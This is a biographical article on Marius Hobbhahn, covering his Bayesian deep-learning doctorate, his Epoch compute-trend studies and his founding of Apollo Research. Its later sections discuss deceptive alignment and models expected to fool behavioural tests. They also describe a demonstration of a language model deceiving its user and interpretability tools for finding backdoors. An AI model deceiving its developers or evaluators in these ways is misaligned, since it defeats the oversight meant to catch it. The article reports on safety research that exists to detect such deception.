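# Marius Hobbhahn: from machine learning in Tübingen to founding Apollo Research

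## Who is Marius Hobbhahn, and what did he work on in Tübingen?

Marius Hobbhahn is a German machine learning researcher who co-founded Apollo Research in London in 2023 and is its chief executive. Apollo tests advanced AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that differ from those their developers or users intend. It mainly uses evaluations, or evals, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *Marius Hobbhahn*, Apollo evaluates models before release for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hobbhahn also lists interpretability as a research interest, meaning research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation.

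For his doctorate in Tübingen, Hobbhahn worked on the statistical problem of getting a usable measure of uncertainty from a neural network without much extra computing time.

### Degrees and doctorate

Hobbhahn comes from Nuremberg and took all his degrees at the University of Tübingen, in south-west Germany. His website lists bachelor's degrees in cognitive science (2015–2018) and computer science (2016–2019) and a master's in machine learning (2018–2020). From 2020 to 2023 he did doctoral research at the International Max Planck Research School on making Bayesian machine learning fast and scalable. His supervisor was Philipp Hennig, who holds the chair for the Methods of Machine Learning. Hennig took his PhD at Cambridge in David MacKay's group, according to the University of Tübingen's page *Prof. Dr. Philipp Hennig*. An old idea of MacKay's is central to Hobbhahn's main paper.

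Before that work appeared in print, he also wrote a 2020 conference paper with Martin Butz's group on classifying sequences with ensembles of recurrent neural networks. As a doctoral student, he was a teaching assistant for courses in probabilistic machine learning and data literacy, and in 2021 he led the team of twelve that organised the doctoral symposium of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. From June 2022, he worked part-time for the forecasting group Epoch and took on AI alignment projects.

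Hobbhahn has the doctorate, though records disagree about its dates. In April 2024, his website still described the PhD as "currently writing thesis". His thesis, *Toward fast and scalable Bayesian Machine Learning* (Hobbhahn, 2024), has acknowledgments dated 15 July 2024 and names Hennig and Jakob Macke as examiners, but gives the date of the oral examination as "TBD". The University of Tübingen now lists "Dr. Marius Hobbhahn" among its former doctoral researchers, with the years 2022–2025 but no examination date. German universities confer the title only after the oral examination, so he must have passed it after July 2024 and, according to that list, no later than 2025.

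The 2020–2023 dates are Hobbhahn's own, and he also gave them in the Tübingen AI Center's interview *Meet our Alumnus*. They probably cover his years of research, since he left for Apollo in May 2023. Biographies such as *Marius Hobbhahn*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, correctly say he has a PhD in Bayesian machine learning.

### Why a classifier's confidence misleads

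A neural network that sorts images into K classes produces K raw scores, called logits. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all K exponentials. The output looks like a measure of confidence, and people would like to use it as one in medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

The softmax output is a poor measure of a network's uncertainty. Ordinary training picks a single set of weights that fits the data well, and the softmax output doesn't show how many other sets would have fitted almost as well. Networks of ReLU units, a common type that passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero, have a second problem. Far from the training data, their logits typically grow in proportion to the distance, as do the gaps between them. Because softmax uses exponentials, a gap of 5 between two logits already means odds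 of about 148 to 1. The network can therefore assign a class probability close to one to an image unlike anything in the training set.

One response is a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights so that uncertainty about them carries through to the prediction. For a large network, the exact distribution is too complicated to compute. The Laplace approximation takes little computation because it replaces that distribution with a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on its peak. You train the network as usual, then measure how sharply the training error curves around the final weights. Where the curve is flat, the data hardly constrain the weight and the Gaussian is wide. In his larger experiments, Hobbhahn did this for the last layer only. On his hardware, training a mid-sized image network took 71.5 minutes, and the extra pass to measure the curvature took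 about 29 seconds.

For any given input, a Gaussian over the last layer's weights yields a Gaussian over the logits, with a mean μ_k for each class and a covariance matrix Σ, whose diagonal entries Σ_kk are the variances. This takes little computation. The last step takes much more, because no exact formula is known for what softmax does to a Gaussian. The usual remedy is to draw, say, 1,000 random logit vectors, put each through softmax and average the results. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Each sample also takes more computation when there are more classes, and the sampling has to be repeated for every new input.

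### The Laplace Bridge

In *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks* (2020), Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig replaced the sampling with one formula. They posted the paper in March 2020 and published it at the conference UAI in 2022. In his thesis, Hobbhahn thanks Agustinus Kristiadi, a doctoral student in the same group, for mentoring him on this first paper. He credits himself there with all of the code, 80 per cent of the writing and 40 per cent of the idea, the same share of the idea as Hennig.

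Their formula converts the Gaussian over the logits into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities that sum to one. A Dirichlet has one positive parameter α_k per class. The mean probability of class k is α_k divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum concentrates the distribution more tightly around its mean.

The formula comes from working in the opposite direction, as MacKay did in 1998 when he wanted to approximate a Dirichlet with a Gaussian. Doing so directly fails because a Gaussian extends over all real numbers, while probabilities must lie between zero and one. The Dirichlet density is also proportional to the product of the terms π_k^(α_k − 1), where π_k is the probability of class k. If any α_k is below 1, the density goes to infinity at the boundary, so there is no proper peak on which to centre a Gaussian.

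MacKay's way out was to change variables. Write the probabilities as the softmax of a vector of logits and express the density in terms of those logits. A change of variables always brings in a factor for how much the mapping stretches or squeezes space, and here that factor is the product of all the π_k. Every exponent therefore goes up by one, and the density becomes proportional to the product of the terms π_k^α_k. This version has a single peak even when some α_k is below 1, it extends over all real numbers, and it looks a good deal like a bell curve. A Laplace approximation now works. Its mean is

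μ_k = log α_k − (the average of log α over all K classes),

and the curvature at the peak supplies the covariance. The subtraction is there because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. MacKay's construction settles the matter by making the logits sum to zero.

That takes you from Dirichlet to Gaussian. A neural network needs the opposite direction, which Hennig and others had worked out by 2012 for a different purpose:

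α_k = (1 / Σ_kk) × [1 − 2/K + (e^(μ_k) / K²) × (e^(−μ_1) + … + e^(−μ_K))]

The Laplace Bridge is the name for this pair of mappings, and carrying it over to Bayesian neural networks was the paper's contribution.

In an example with three classes, the logits have means of −0.366, −0.366 and 0.732 and variances of 0.296, 0.296 and 0.185. The three terms e^(−μ) add up to about 3.365. For the first class, e^(−0.366) is about 0.693, so the bracket is 1/3 + 0.693 × 3.365 / 9, or about 0.593, and dividing by 0.296 gives α = 2. The second class also has α = 2. For the third, the bracket is 1.111, and dividing by 0.185 gives α = 6. The result is a Dirichlet with parameters (2, 2, 6) and mean probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

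Halving all three variances leaves the brackets unchanged and doubles every α, to (4, 4, 12). The mean probabilities are still 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, but the standard deviation of the third probability drops from about 0.15 to about 0.11. An ordinary classifier would give the same three probabilities in both cases.

### How it performed

Hobbhahn and colleagues compared the Bridge with drawing 1,000 samples on several standard image collections and found the Bridge about 400 times faster on average. They chose 1,000 because, in a separate test with three classes, sampling needed between 750 and 10,000 draws to describe the distribution as accurately as the Bridge.

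The factor of 400 applies only to the final step. For the whole test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network itself took 0.448 seconds. Sampling added 8.183 seconds, while the Bridge added 0.014, so using the Bridge made the full prediction roughly 19 times faster. Taking only ten samples would add just 0.117 seconds, leaving much less reason to switch to the Bridge.

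The Bridge did about as well as sampling on the main test, which was whether the uncertainty could separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The researchers measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 was given SVHN, photographs of house numbers, sampling scored 0.933 and the Bridge 0.934. With CIFAR-100, a more varied set of photographs, as the unfamiliar data, sampling was ahead by 0.889 to 0.866. When a network trained on CIFAR-100 was tested against house numbers, the Bridge was ahead by 0.815 to 0.795.

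Hobbhahn and colleagues also used the Dirichlet to vary how many labels they predicted for each picture, which an average over samples does not allow. The usual score on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the five most probable. Five is arbitrary, since some pictures are clear and others could be any of a dozen things. For each class, the Dirichlet gives a distribution over that class's probability. Their procedure starts with the most probable class and adds the next one as long as the two distributions overlap by more than a threshold, such as 5 per cent. One picture of a laptop yields only "laptop", while another yields both "notebook" and "laptop". The lists had 1.688 entries on average and contained the right label 79.7 per cent of the time, against 74.4 per cent for the single best guess. Some improvement is expected,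 because any longer list catches more correct labels. The more useful finding is that most lists still had one entry, so the extra labels went to the doubtful cases.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula uses only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, so it mostly loses information about correlations, such as whether the logits for "notebook" and "laptop" tend to rise and fall together. A Dirichlet can't avoid this, because with 1,000 classes it has only 1,000 free parameters, while a Gaussian has about half a million. The formula's error is also fixed, whereas the error from sampling can be reduced by drawing more samples.

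The three-class example also shows a less obvious weakness. Halving the variances didn't change the mean probabilities, and multiplying the variances by ten wouldn't either. With real samples, the average would move towards a roughly even split as the variances grew, which is what one wants when a network is given unfamiliar input. The 2020 results show signs of the same problem. In one version of the house-number test, the average top confidence was 0.484 with sampling and 0.648 with the Bridge. AUROC doesn't detect this because it depends only on the order of the confidences.

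By the time of the thesis, Hobbhahn had identified that the plain Bridge is overconfident far from the training data, which is the fault Bayesian networks are supposed to fix. He explains that the mean enters the formula through an exponential and the variance only through a division, so a large variance can't make up for a large mean.

He added two corrections. One shifts the Gaussian so that its logits sum to zero, as MacKay's derivation requires. This step uses the full covariance matrix, but the formula that follows still uses only the diagonal. The other rescales the Gaussian before applying the formula. It divides the average variance by √(K/2) to get a number c, then divides the means by √c and the variances by c. When c is large, this shrinks the means and so lowers the confidence. Hobbhahn says he found the rescaling by experiment and has no first-principles derivation of it.

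The results were uneven in his own tests. The figures below are calibration errors on unfamiliar images (the average gap between confidence and accuracy), so lower is better.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Sampling | Plain Bridge | Rescaled Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.379 | 0.691 | 0.220 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.309 | 0.652 | 0.155 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.474 | 0.239 | 0.834 |
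| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.470 | 0.207 | 0.842 |

The rescaling turns the worst method into the best with ten classes but does the reverse with a hundred, probably because √(K/2) is then about 7, c becomes small, and the correction pushes confidence up. The rescaled version is also underconfident on familiar data. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, its average confidence was 0.517, while its accuracy was about 95 per cent. Later work therefore corrected the Bridge only in part, and only for some uses. Hobbhahn himself remarked that needing such a term "makes the LB overall less appealing as a method".

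### Laplace Matching and later uses

In 2021, Hobbhahn and Hennig extended the method beyond the Dirichlet in *Laplace Matching for fast Approximate Inference in Generalized Linear Models*. As before, they changed variables to make a distribution look like a bell curve, fitted a Gaussian to the result, and wrote down formulas for converting between the two. They did this for eight families of distributions, including the beta for yes-or-no data, the gamma for counts and the inverse Wishart for covariance matrices.

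The conversion is meant to make many Gaussian methods usable on data that are not Gaussian. Hobbhahn and Hennig used one such method, the Gaussian process, which fits smooth curves with error bars, to model the vote shares of nine parties in the 19 German federal elections from 1949 to 2017. On the data from a single voting precinct in Tübingen, a specialised sampler needed about 1,000 samples to match the accuracy of the direct formula. The conversion took less than a tenth of a second in all their experiments. In an experiment on how four currencies vary together, the established sampling method ran for about 23 hours without producing usable results, while their method finished in under two seconds.

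Accuracy was more mixed. Laplace Matching made the smallest average errors on three of five collections of count data, and a plain Gaussian process that took no account of the data type did better on the other two. The error bars were worse. About 95 per cent of test points should fall within two standard deviations of the prediction, but only 17 per cent did on data about visits to the doctor, and fewer than half did on three of the other collections. That is a serious shortcoming in a method meant to measure uncertainty, even in a fast method. Each main chapter of the thesis ends with a section headed "Practical Advice & Honest Thoughts". In this one, Hobbhahn recommends the method as a baseline to try before something slower, and notes that it is hard to tell in advance how good the approximation will be. The third paper in the thesis applies the same method to networks with several kinds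 of data attached, such as the social ties in an Indian village.

Other researchers have since found a use for the Bridge that Hobbhahn did not pursue. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) applies it to guarantees against adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image that flip a classifier's answer. Randomized smoothing, a standard way to get such a guarantee, adds random noise to the image thousands of times, counts how often the classifier picks each class, and uses the top class's share to calculate a radius within which no change can alter the result. This typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per image, because each noisy copy needs its own run.

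Lin and colleagues run the network once. They estimate how the noise would spread the logits, treat that spread as a Gaussian, apply the formula from the 2020 paper and sample from the resulting Dirichlet, which takes almost no computation. They report stronger guarantees than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with close to a tenth of the computation per image, and speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. Their statistical bound covers the draws from the Dirichlet, so it applies to the real network only as far as the Dirichlet describes what noise does to that network. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that their certificates are valid, but a certificate depends on the Bridge getting the probability itself right, whereas Hobbhahn's tests only required it to rank familiar images ahead of unfamiliar ones.

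## What did he find at Epoch, and how did he move into alignment research?

During his doctorate, Hobbhahn also worked on two questions that had little to do with Bayesian statistics: how fast AI would advance, and how to make advanced systems pursue the goals their developers intend, a problem researchers call alignment.

Hobbhahn pursued the first question at Epoch, now Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in machine learning and uses them to forecast when AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did. *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022), which Hobbhahn co-wrote, introduced the group on 27 June 2022. By his own account, he was a part-time research fellow there from June 2022 to April 2023.

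Hobbhahn was one of Epoch AI's seven founding members. Jaime Sevilla was the director, Tamay Besiroglu was the associate director, and Lennart Heim worked on what the findings meant for policy. In its version of the announcement, Epoch AI described Hobbhahn's job as modeling AI timelines and takeoff, meaning when advanced AI will arrive and how quickly it will improve after that.

### Why compute and hardware prices matter

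Progress in machine learning depends on algorithms, data and compute. Compute is the easiest of these to measure, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Epoch therefore tracks training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

Hardware prices matter because the compute in a training run is roughly the money spent on chips, times the operations per second each dollar buys, times the length of the run. A forecaster who knows how fast chips are getting cheaper can work out how much of the growth in compute must come from bigger budgets or longer runs, neither of which can grow forever.

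### Three eras of training compute

Hobbhahn's main paper with the group came out four months before the announcement, when his only listed affiliation was still the University of Tübingen. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems dating back to 1952. Hobbhahn is fifth of the six authors, all of whom became founding members of Epoch. Most had also worked on the underlying dataset in 2021.

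A system counted as a milestone if it had major historical influence, significantly improved on earlier results, or had more than 1,000 citations. The researchers estimated training compute by either counting a model's operations directly or multiplying its training time by the speed of its hardware. Many developers hadn't published the details. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) explains that the team often assumed the chips ran at 10 per cent of their top speed, and sometimes guessed the chip from the year of publication. Such errors matter less because the estimates span about twenty orders of magnitude.

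The main results were:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 months |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022 (regular-scale models) | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months |
| Large-scale models, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 months |

Growth in the first period roughly follows Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth then sped up around 2010, and starting the new era in 2010 or 2012 makes almost no difference to the result. The large-scale era begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Companies with large budgets started training models with about a hundred or more times the compute that the existing trend implied.

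An earlier OpenAI analysis had found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while another researcher found one of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the difference to small samples and to fitting a single line through two groups of models.

The third era is the weakest part of the paper. The researchers picked out the large-scale models by intuition, then found a statistical threshold that matched their choice. They wrote that they were not confident in the distinction and that the slower growth of the large models might be noise. The slower growth probably was noise, or at least temporary. Epoch AI now refers readers to a newer estimate that the compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, doubling every five to six months. A doubling time of 9.9 months would mean only a 2.3-fold increase a year.

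### What a dollar of hardware buys

Hobbhahn had a larger part in the work on hardware prices. In *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), published by Epoch AI, he and Besiroglu studied graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most large AI models. They merged two existing datasets, removed duplicates and dropped GPUs from before 2006, which were not yet built for general computing. That left 470 GPU models from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. They divided each one's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its price, then fitted an exponential trend to the results.

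Price-performance, in FLOP/s per dollar, doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. To turn that into a yearly rate, raise 2 to the power of one over the doubling time:

2^(1/2.46) = 2^0.407 ≈ 1.33

So a dollar bought about 33 per cent more computing speed each year. The same sum gives the other growth rates below.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
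|---|---|---|---|
| All 470 GPUs | 2.46 years | 33% | 17-fold |
| 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 2.07 years | 40% | 28-fold |
| Best GPU of each month (57 models) | 2.95 years | 26% | 10-fold |
| Moore's law | 2 years | 41% | 32-fold |
| Huang's law | 1.08 years | 90% | 625-fold |

Huang's law is a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu concluded that it strongly overstated the trend. Comparing their trend with Huang's law or Moore's law is loose, because Huang's law is about raw speed, Moore's law is about transistors, and neither includes price. But raw speed in their data doubled only every 2.31 years, so price doesn't explain the gap between Huang's law and their trend.

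The faster figure for machine learning chips is uncertain, because its interval runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years and easily includes the figure for all GPUs. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also suspected that laboratories had started buying better chips, which would make the trend steeper even if hardware was not improving any faster. They settled on about 2.5 years as the best estimate, which gave firmer support to the number Ajeya Cotra had assumed in her 2020 forecast of transformative AI.

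Together, the two studies show that most of the growth in compute came from something other than cheaper chips. If training compute doubles every six months, it grows fourfold a year. Hardware accounts for a factor of 1.33, which leaves a factor of about three for bigger budgets, longer runs and better use of the chips.

### How the estimate has held up

In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar had grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 per cent interval for annual growth is 36 to 66 per cent.

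In 2022, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu counted each GPU model once, however many units it sold. The new estimate instead divides the total computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter, across 24 types, by what buyers spent on them, so a chip that sells well counts for more. It also corrects for inflation (without the correction, growth is 45 per cent) and weights each operation by the number of bits it handles, so a chip gets no extra credit for doing twice as many operations at half the precision.

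A measure weighted by spending jumps when buyers change to a new generation. In the last quarter of 2024, Nvidia's H100 and H200 took about half of the spending. A year later they took 1 per cent, and about half went on the GB300, which delivers 2.3 times as much per dollar. Growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then close to 100 per cent a year. With three years of data and one big changeover, the 49 per cent figure is a good guide to what buyers have recently been getting but a much weaker guide to the long-run rate.

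In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues used a method closer to that of the 2022 study. They counted each model once, but their 102 models were all Nvidia data-centre GPUs, released from 2007 to 2025. One of the authors, Neil Thompson, had advised Epoch when it was founded. At launch prices, not adjusted for inflation, performance per dollar grew by 31 per cent a year in 32-bit arithmetic and 41 per cent in the 16-bit arithmetic that is now common in AI. They left about a third of the chips out of this calculation because they couldn't find a price for them.

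The 31 per cent is very close to Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's 33 per cent, but the underlying trends differ. The speed of the data-centre chips rose by 51 per cent a year, partly because Del Sozzo and colleagues count tensor cores, which are circuits for the matrix multiplication used in AI. Prices rose by about 15 per cent a year and offset much of that gain. In the 2022 data, speed and speed per dollar grew at nearly the same rate. The older estimate still looks reasonable as a long-run average for 32-bit arithmetic, but predictions based on it would probably have been too low for what AI companies would get for their money after 2023.

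Hobbhahn co-wrote two follow-ups. In *Predicting GPU performance* (2022), he and Besiroglu modelled what happens when transistors can't shrink any further, and forecast that GPUs of the current kind would stop improving between 2027 and 2035. *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023), written with Heim and Gökçe Aydos and published after he had left for Apollo, found that memory size and bandwidth doubled only about every four years, much more slowly than arithmetic speed.

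### First alignment work

Hobbhahn's alignment research started before Epoch existed, at the 2021/22 AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme for people trying out the field. He later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the Camp "influenced my decision to go deeper into AI safety", and that the MATS training programme had a bigger effect on him. He doesn't explain there what convinced him that the problem was important.

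At the Camp, he worked with Eric Landgrebe on a project supervised by Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR. Even if engineers learn how to align an AI with human values, someone still has to decide which values, and people disagree. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe wanted to know whether people could at least agree on a method for settling their disagreements. They called such a method a reflection mechanism.

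They surveyed about 1,000 online workers in the United States, who were not representative of the population. About 20 per cent strongly agreed that abortion early in pregnancy was immoral, and about 45 per cent strongly disagreed. More than 80 per cent thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief in the next ten years.

The participants then rated seven ways of arriving at a good social policy: democracy, world-class experts, maximising happiness, maximising consent, friends and family, thinking for a long time, and debate between well-intentioned experts. They rated each one in four situations, the first of which was left open. The second was a future society in which everyone is well-meaning and smarter than the smartest people today. The third was the same society, but with the method leading to the opposite of the participant's own view. The fourth was like the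 third, but specifically about abortion.

Support was highest in the ideal society and fell when the result went against the participant. Even on abortion, participants on average viewed every mechanism favourably except friends and family. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe concluded that developers might win wider support by aligning AI with a procedure such as democracy or debate than by aligning it with particular moral beliefs.

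They called this mild evidence, and that seems right. People tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, the questions never mentioned AI, and it is easy to promise to accept the verdict of a society of benevolent geniuses. The second survey was a better test because the researchers worded it to try to break their own result. In the workshop paper *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (2022), they and Barnes report that the main findings held in ordinary settings but weakened when, for example, people with the opposite moral or political beliefs made the decisions. In real politics, opponents often do make the decisions. In March 2023 the three published another survey, about AI assistants, government advisers and robots. According to the forum post *Aligned with who?*, they concluded that the current default way of choosing an AI's values would lead to the setting participants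 liked least.

### Deceptive alignment and language models

The topic closest to Hobbhahn's later work at Apollo was deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but has others. In September 2022, he posted an essay titled *AGI safety researchers should focus (only/mostly) on deceptive alignment*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) He defined deceptive alignment broadly, as an AI that seems aligned and passes all relevant checks but isn't aligned, which covers any fault the checks miss. One reader called the essay's advice "actively harmful" and objected that it then moved straight to a much narrower meaning.

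Hobbhahn changed the title to *Why deceptive alignment matters for AGI safety*, explaining that his original message was "too strong" and that he was much less certain about how advanced AI would fail. He had also rewritten the essay before posting it because, after his first draft, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger published an argument that deceptive alignment is the default result of the usual way of training neural networks. Hobbhahn recommended that everyone read Hubinger's argument, shortened his own case that deception was likely, and focused on why researchers should work on the problem. Hubinger also mentored him in MATS, then called SERI MATS, where Hobbhahn researched deceptive alignment.

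Hobbhahn also ran experiments on language models. In *Investigating Causal Understanding in LLMs*, Hobbhahn, Lieberum and Seiler (2022) tested whether models could tell cause from effect. A typical question gave two sentences, "My car got dirty" and "I washed the car", and asked which caused the other. The researchers then swapped the sentences or asked the opposite question, which changes the form of the problem but not its content. They also tried to mislead the models by showing them a solved example that followed a different pattern from the real question.

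The models did worse when form and content conflicted, so they were not answering from the content alone. The models were from 2022, and the result is weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful, because asking a question only one way can't show whether a model understood it or just recognised the pattern.

### Grants and mentoring

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Hobbhahn a $30,103 stipend for nine months of independent AI safety research alongside his PhD, starting on 1 July 2022. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose team made the grant, cites his posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, and his membership of the German Scholarship Foundation. The stipend covered almost the same months as his part-time job at Epoch. He also had a grant from Emergent Ventures to study how Bayesian machine learning could help AI safety, the only project described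 here that drew directly on his thesis.

In June 2022 he had also started a mentoring programme, with separate money from the Long-Term Future Fund. That November, in *Announcing AI safety mentors and mentees*, he explained that he wanted more people in full-time AI safety jobs sooner and thought the field was short of mentors. Existing courses often ran only once a year or required full-time attendance. His programme paired each newcomer with a researcher for a 30- to 60-minute conversation every few weeks, and required less than ten minutes of paperwork.

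The pilot had five mentors and 10 to 15 mentees. Three mentees had finished or nearly finished by November. They had been paid to take part, and they guessed that the pilot had raised their chances of going deeper into AI safety by 15, 20 and 30 percentage points. Hobbhahn acknowledged that the effect was hard to measure. He stopped paying mentees by default because some had overestimated how much time they could spare. Three of the mentors thought the pilot had been worth their time, and the other two thought it would be with some changes. In 2023 he mentored seven more students through SPAR, a similar programme at Berkeley.

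## How was Apollo Research founded, and how has it changed as an organisation?

In his 2022 essay, Hobbhahn urged more researchers to work on deceptive alignment. In the forum post *Announcing Apollo Research* on 30 May 2023, he introduced a London-based group that would do so full time. The group would build tests for deception and, if AI companies let it, serve as an outside auditor, using the tests on the most advanced models.

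Apollo started with eight people, which Hobbhahn thought was a lot for a new organisation. He was director and chief executive. Lee Sharkey, his co-founder, led research and strategy, and Chris Akin, who had more than 15 years' experience of growing start-ups, ran operations. Dan Braun was lead engineer. Lucius Bushnaq and Mikita Balesni were research scientists, and Jérémy Scheurer planned to join them in the same role a few months later. Beren Millidge soon left on good terms for another opportunity. Many of the others had worked together before, and all of them agreed on what to do first.

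### Why they started with deception

The founders considered deceptive alignment crucial to many scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe, and they thought many solutions depend on detecting it. Researchers testing a new alignment method can't tell whether it worked if the model may be faking the result. Lawmakers are more likely to act on a failure they can see, and a company needs evidence about its own model before releasing it. Good detection would let developers notice a failure and try again, when they might otherwise get only one attempt. The founders didn't think detection alone would make AI safe, because someone would still have to solve the alignment problem.

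This plan is difficult because a model good enough at deception will also deceive the test. Hobbhahn and his colleagues expected sufficiently capable models to fool every behavioural evaluation, meaning any test that looks only at what a model does. Interpretability might avoid this problem, but in 2023 it didn't work well enough on the largest models.

The founders split the work in two and planned to combine the halves later. The behavioural team would break deception down into simpler abilities and measure each one, using prompts and small amounts of extra training. The interpretability team would study superposition, the tendency of networks to store many unrelated concepts in the same neurons. It also wanted to test interpretability tools against known answers, for example by checking whether a tool could find a hidden backdoor in a network. If the tools proved inadequate for auditing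 dangerous models, the founders promised to say so publicly and to argue against building or releasing such models.

Beth Barnes's ARC Evals (later METR) already tested models for a wide range of dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves or acquiring resources, and relied mostly on behavioural tests. Apollo would concentrate on deception and what it requires, and do basic interpretability research from the start. Hobbhahn called the two approaches complementary, and added that a second team would be worth having even if it did nothing differently.

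### Could the tests themselves be dangerous?

Some people had objected that a team looking for deception might create a deceptive model by accident, or publish instructions that others could use to make one. The founders called this plausible but argued that current models were too weak to do the damage they worried about, so learning what was coming was worth the risk for now. They also said they could test the parts of deception separately, by checking whether a model has goals, can reason about how to reach them, and understands its own situation. They compared this to finding out that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but can't build one.

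The first reply gets weaker with every new generation of models, and the founders recognised this when they promised to keep reviewing it. The second was never a firm limit, because they reserved the right to test for deception directly in controlled settings. Apollo soon did so in a demonstration for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which showed a language model deceiving its user. Another project, which sounded even riskier, tried to show how training a model purely on results could make it deceptively aligned. Apollo Research (2024) explained in *The First Year Of Apollo Research* that it had cut this project down drastically because it was too big.

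Apollo Research's present rule is stricter. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) includes a promise never to actively train models for catastrophically dangerous behaviour. Every new project also starts at the highest level of secrecy, and staff have to justify sharing more. Apollo had earlier kept its interpretability work private for the first six months, for fear of helping others build more capable AI. It later concluded that the lack of outside feedback had been a bigger drawback than it expected, but remained unsure whether the decision had been wrong.

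### Money and growth

Apollo had enough money to start, but Hobbhahn estimated a funding gap of $1.4 million for the first year. He also thought it could make good use of another $7–10 million, an estimate he had increased from $4–6 million within days of the announcement after revising the hiring plan. The largest early grant was $1,535,480 from Open Philanthropy, a big American philanthropic funder, awarded in June 2023 (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023).

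That summer Apollo asked for about $600,000 more on Manifund, a website where donors discuss grants in public. In the request, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, it said it also had about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from smaller donors. This existing funding would pay the current team for about a year but wouldn't cover the hires it wanted to make.

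Sympathetic funders discussed their worries about Apollo publicly on Manifund. Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume jointly granted $300,000, of which Hubinger gave $100,000. Hubinger, who declared a conflict of interest for mentoring Hobbhahn, said Apollo's agenda was close to the one he would have designed himself. But he thought Apollo might grow too quickly, and that a small outside group might struggle to get access to the best models. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, found Apollo expensive per person and wanted it to stay a non-profit. He guessed that the big funders were holding back because they feared creating another company that would speed up AI development.

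Apollo Research answered that it trained no models, and that becoming a company that did would take a lot of effort. It budgeted about $200,000 a year per person, including computing and office costs, and said its salaries were a tenth to a half of what the large AI companies paid. It could pause hiring at any time, but a new hiring round took three months. It hoped to have 15 to 30 people by June 2024 if it received the funding.

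By May 2024 Apollo had 15 full-time staff, up from 7 about eight months earlier. It had also gained some of the access that Hubinger had doubted it would get. OpenAI let Apollo look for weaknesses in a service for customising models before releasing it, and the UK's AI Safety Institute hired Apollo to help build deception tests. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reports that the organisation later tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release and hired five more people in the second half of 2024.

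After a year, Apollo had seven philanthropic funders and two commercial contracts, but its leaders still spent much of their time looking for money, and some of the people it wanted to hire or keep took industry jobs instead. Open Philanthropy later gave another $2,178,700 for general support. In December 2024, Apollo had enough money for about nine months and was still looking for recurring donations of at least a million dollars.

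### The end of the interpretability team

In its first year, the interpretability team published an improved way of training sparse autoencoders, which are tools meant to separate the concepts a network has mixed together. It also spent about nine months developing a new framework and a method to go with it, but the method gave mostly negative results. Apollo Research admitted that it had moved to large models before it was sure the method worked on small ones.

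By December 2024 the team was working on another method, which breaks a network's weights into simple parts that each do a recognisable job. Apollo wanted to become a centre for interpretability research outside the big AI companies, and was looking for a large funder for this. Sharkey, who led the team, has since left. MATS's *Lee Sharkey* lists his current employer as Goodfire, an interpretability company, where his team develops similar methods. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, but none for interpretability. The change may have happened because Apollo did not find the funder, but that is a guess.

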